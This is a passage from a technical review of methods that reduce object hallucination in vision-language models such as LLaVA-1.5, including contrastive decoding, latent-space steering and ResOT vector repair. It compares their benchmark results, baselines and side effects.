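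The CONCOR benchmark replaces yes-or-no questions with a choice between objects that are present in an image and objects that are absent, using 2,000 MSCOCO images. It also measures how often a contrastive method raises the score of the present objects relative to the absent ones. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD did so for 41.6 percent of the questions and AvisC for 98.3 percent. Accuracy was 71.1 percent with neither method, 69.2 percent with VCD and 83.1 percent with AvisC. Tripling the strength of the correction lowered VCD's accuracy to 63.3 percent and raised AvisC's to 87.2 percent.

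The direction of a correction can also depend on the model. A method that contrasts the normal prompt with a misleading instruction favoured objects that were in the image in 93.6 percent of questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in 5.6 percent for InstructBLIP-13B.

AvisC may improve accuracy simply by making sampling behave more like greedy decoding. In the answers it corrected, it raised the scores of all the options, by 17.4 for the correct object and by 14.5 to 16.2 for the others. If the altered run gives every option about the same score, subtracting it doubles the existing gaps between options, so sampling picks the top option more often. The accuracy figures come from sampled answers, so a comparison with greedy decoding would help to separate this effect from a real correction.

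Other contrastive methods may do better than VCD. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) reports that a newer method improved POPE accuracy by 6.4 percent on average over greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports gains on the newer Cambrian-8B and Molmo-7B-D, but its method samples answers and uses the same plausibility constraint, so Yin and colleagues' objection could apply to its results.

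### Steering the model's internal vectors

Another kind of remedy changes the vectors inside the model before it scores any words. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and Zou (2025) made 50 slightly altered copies of each image and measured how much the vision encoder's features varied. Most features were stable, but about 15 percent varied a lot. The researchers argue that the language model, which developers train largely separately from the encoder, reacts too strongly to these unstable features.

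Averaging the features of many noisy copies of an image lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object, while adding noise without averaging raised it. This is good evidence that the image features affect hallucination, but weaker evidence that the language model is too sensitive to them, because the experiment changed only the features. Averaging also removes detail, which could make a model name fewer objects.

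Running an image through the encoder many times is slow, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. For each example image $v_i$, they mask random parts in *m* different ways, average the resulting internal vectors and subtract the original vector:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h\bigl(C_j(v_i)\bigr) - h(v_i)$$

Here $C_j$ is a random mask and *h* is the vector at one layer and position of the encoder. Each difference depends partly on the particular image. Principal component analysis finds the main direction that the differences share, $d_{\text{vision}}$. When the model receives a new image, the software adds a fixed amount of this direction to the encoder's vectors:

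$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,d_{\text{vision}}$$

A second direction acts on the language model. To find it, the researchers use a GPT model to add hallucinations to correct captions, then subtract the internal vectors of each hallucinated caption from those of the correct one. The main direction of these differences should point from hallucinated text towards correct text. Both directions come from fewer than 100 examples and stay the same for every image and question.

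The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. F1 treats one minus CHAIR_i as precision.

| Change | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 102.2 |
| Vision encoder only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| Language model only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 93.8 |

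Each direction reduced hallucination and increased recall, even though the descriptions became 8 to 10 percent shorter. This is a real improvement because the model named more real objects in less text. Using both directions lowered hallucination further but lost some of the gain in recall, so F1 hardly changed. In InstructBLIP, using both lowered CHAIR_s from 54.0 to 43.4 percent but also lowered recall from 71.1 to 70.1 percent, whereas changing only the encoder raised recall to 72.5 percent. The second direction may therefore work partly by making the model name fewer objects, including real ones.

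The gains on yes-or-no questions are less certain. Liu and colleagues report that steering raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy from 79.8 to 86.5 percent. When Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *From Suppression to Repair* with greedy decoding as the baseline, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose only from 84.2 to 85.2 percent, and InstructBLIP's fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.7 percent. The effect on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions held up much better, with CHAIR_s falling from 51.4 to 32.2 percent.

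The gain reported in *CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also depends on the choice of baseline. Li, Ye and colleagues noticed that most attention heads attend more to the image when the model is asked for a description than when it is asked other questions. Their method adds the average change caused by such a request to selected heads. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random version of POPE from 83.3 to 89.9 percent. But the baseline scores for LLaVA-1.5 are identical to those obtained with sampling in the original VCD study. Ma and colleagues measured 88.7 percent for the same model and version of POPE with greedy decoding, so the true gain may be much smaller.

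### Strengthening vision and weakening language together

If hallucination comes from weak visual evidence and a strong prior, correcting both seems natural. *One Token, Two Fates* (Fa, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing remedies of either kind fall short. Boosting attention to the image leaves the prior in place, so it can still override the visual evidence in a long description. Using a distorted image to subtract the prior adds noise, because the distortion also causes errors unrelated to the prior.

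Their results partly support this. On POPE with MSCOCO images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.8 percent both without a remedy and with VCD. It scored slightly higher, 85.9 percent, with PAI, a method that boosts attention to the image. Combining PAI with VCD brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that the two interfere because PAI acts inside the model's layers and VCD acts only on the final scores.

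Their own method makes both corrections to the model's internal vectors. To strengthen vision, it makes a flipped, blurred and noisy copy of the image and mixes information from both into a middle layer. To weaken the prior, it runs the model with only five of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens and compares the internal vectors with those from the full image. The difference approximates what the missing tokens contributed, and the method adds more of it to the model's vectors. It computes this difference once per answer, whereas VCD needs a second prediction for every word.

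The first correction alone raised POPE accuracy to 85.6 percent, the second to 86.1 and both together to 86.8. When the researchers masked parts of the image instead of removing tokens, the second correction had no effect (84.8 percent). So how a method weakens the image matters as much as whether it does. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 48.9 to 36.8 percent when descriptions were limited to 128 tokens. These comparisons don't include recall or the descriptions' actual length. MiniGPT-4's POPE accuracy didn't change.

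Ma and colleagues take a similar approach with whole images. They split the photograph into two complementary parts, so that small objects stand out more, and subtract the model's scores for a blank image. On the adversarial version of POPE with MSCOCO images, this raised accuracy from 81.1 percent with greedy decoding to 83.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5, and from 83.2 to 84.3 percent for LLaVA-NeXT. These gains require the model to process four images for each question.

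### Repairing vectors instead of suppressing them

Some remedies remove directions in the model's vectors that are associated with hallucination. But the same directions may also carry useful information, so removing them can make the model give fewer correct answers. Zhao and colleagues address this trade-off with ResOT, a method that instead moves the vectors to where they would normally be in a correct description.

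The method starts with 5,000 images, each with a correct and a hallucinated description. It records the model's internal vectors for both and finds the directions in which the hallucinated ones vary most. It then removes any part of those directions that overlaps with the main directions of the correct ones, and works only in the directions that remain.

In those directions, the software describes each group of vectors by its average and its spread, and calculates the smallest movement that would turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension, a value *z* moves to

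$$T(z) = \mu_F + \frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_H}\,(z - \mu_H)$$

where $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ are the average and standard deviation for correct descriptions, and $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are those for hallucinated ones. Suppose the correct values average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hallucinated values average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 8 then moves to 3, which is still one standard deviation above average. Suppression would set it to 0, which is unusual even for a correct description. Finally, the software estimates how strongly the vector resembles the hallucinated group and moves it only part of the way if the resemblance is weak.

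An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 provides the clearest evidence here that correcting a vector can work better than deleting part of it. The experiment kept the directions the same and changed only how the method used them. Suppressing them lowered CHAIR_s from 51.4 to 37.8 percent, while moving the vectors to their repaired positions lowered it to 29.2 percent. Repair also scored higher on MME, the broader test of vision and reasoning (1,814 compared with 1,785 for suppression).

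It is less clear whether repair avoids the loss of detail. Zhao and colleagues point to LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-1 score, which rose from 0.17 to 0.23. BLEU-1 measures how many of a description's words also appear in human captions. MSCOCO's human captions are short, so a model can also raise this score by writing less. When GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions out of ten, accuracy rose from 5.72 to 6.77 but detail fell from 6.09 to 5.81. The other two models kept or slightly improved their detail scores, but hallucination fell less in InstructBLIP, from 46.2 to 39.8 percent.

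### Remedies in training and at answer time

All the remedies so far in this section work while the model is generating its answer. They need no retraining, and developers can adjust their strength or switch them off. But they can slow every response. Fa and colleagues found that VCD took 2.4 times the normal time per token, while their own method took 1.06 times. ResOT produces text at 81 percent of the normal speed.

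Training-based remedies, by contrast, require developers to collect examples and update the model, but the finished model usually answers at its original speed. However, the changes apply to every question, including those the original model answered correctly. The table compares both kinds of remedy, including some from earlier sections.

| Remedy | When it acts | Newest models in the tests described | Side effect or cost |
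|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | Training | Qwen2-VL-72B | Recognised 85.0% of visible objects, down from 94.6% |
| HalluVL-DPO | Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5 rejected 27.6% of true assumptions |
| ACFT | Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | False-yes rate rose from 5.0% to 9.8% |
| Removing text directions | Answering | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5's recall fell from 77.9% to 75.1% |
| VCD | Answering | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | More false yes answers in two of three older models |
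| Latent-space steering | Answering | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL, mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were 8% shorter |
| Fa and colleagues' method | Answering | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and similar models | 6% more time per token |
| ResOT | Answering | LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2, InstructBLIP | Less detail in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions |

Remedies that involve training and those that don't can both make a model deny objects that are there, so the trade-off can arise either way. The studies of latent-space steering, CAST, ResOT and Fa and colleagues' method compare them only with other remedies that need no training. A fair test would apply one remedy of each kind to the same model, set both to the same recall, and then compare how often each wrongly answers yes and how many objects it invents.

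Most of the large reductions in hallucination in descriptions were measured on LLaVA-1.5 and other models from 2023. Newer models leave less room for improvement. With greedy decoding and no remedy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented objects in 22.8 percent of its descriptions, a lower share than LLaVA-1.5 with ResOT, though the two studies used different set-ups. Obliviate improved LLaVA-1.5's descriptions much more than those of the larger Qwen2-VL models. A remedy that corrects a weakness of LLaVA-1.5 may therefore do little for a newer model without that weakness, while still making it slower or more likely to miss real objects.
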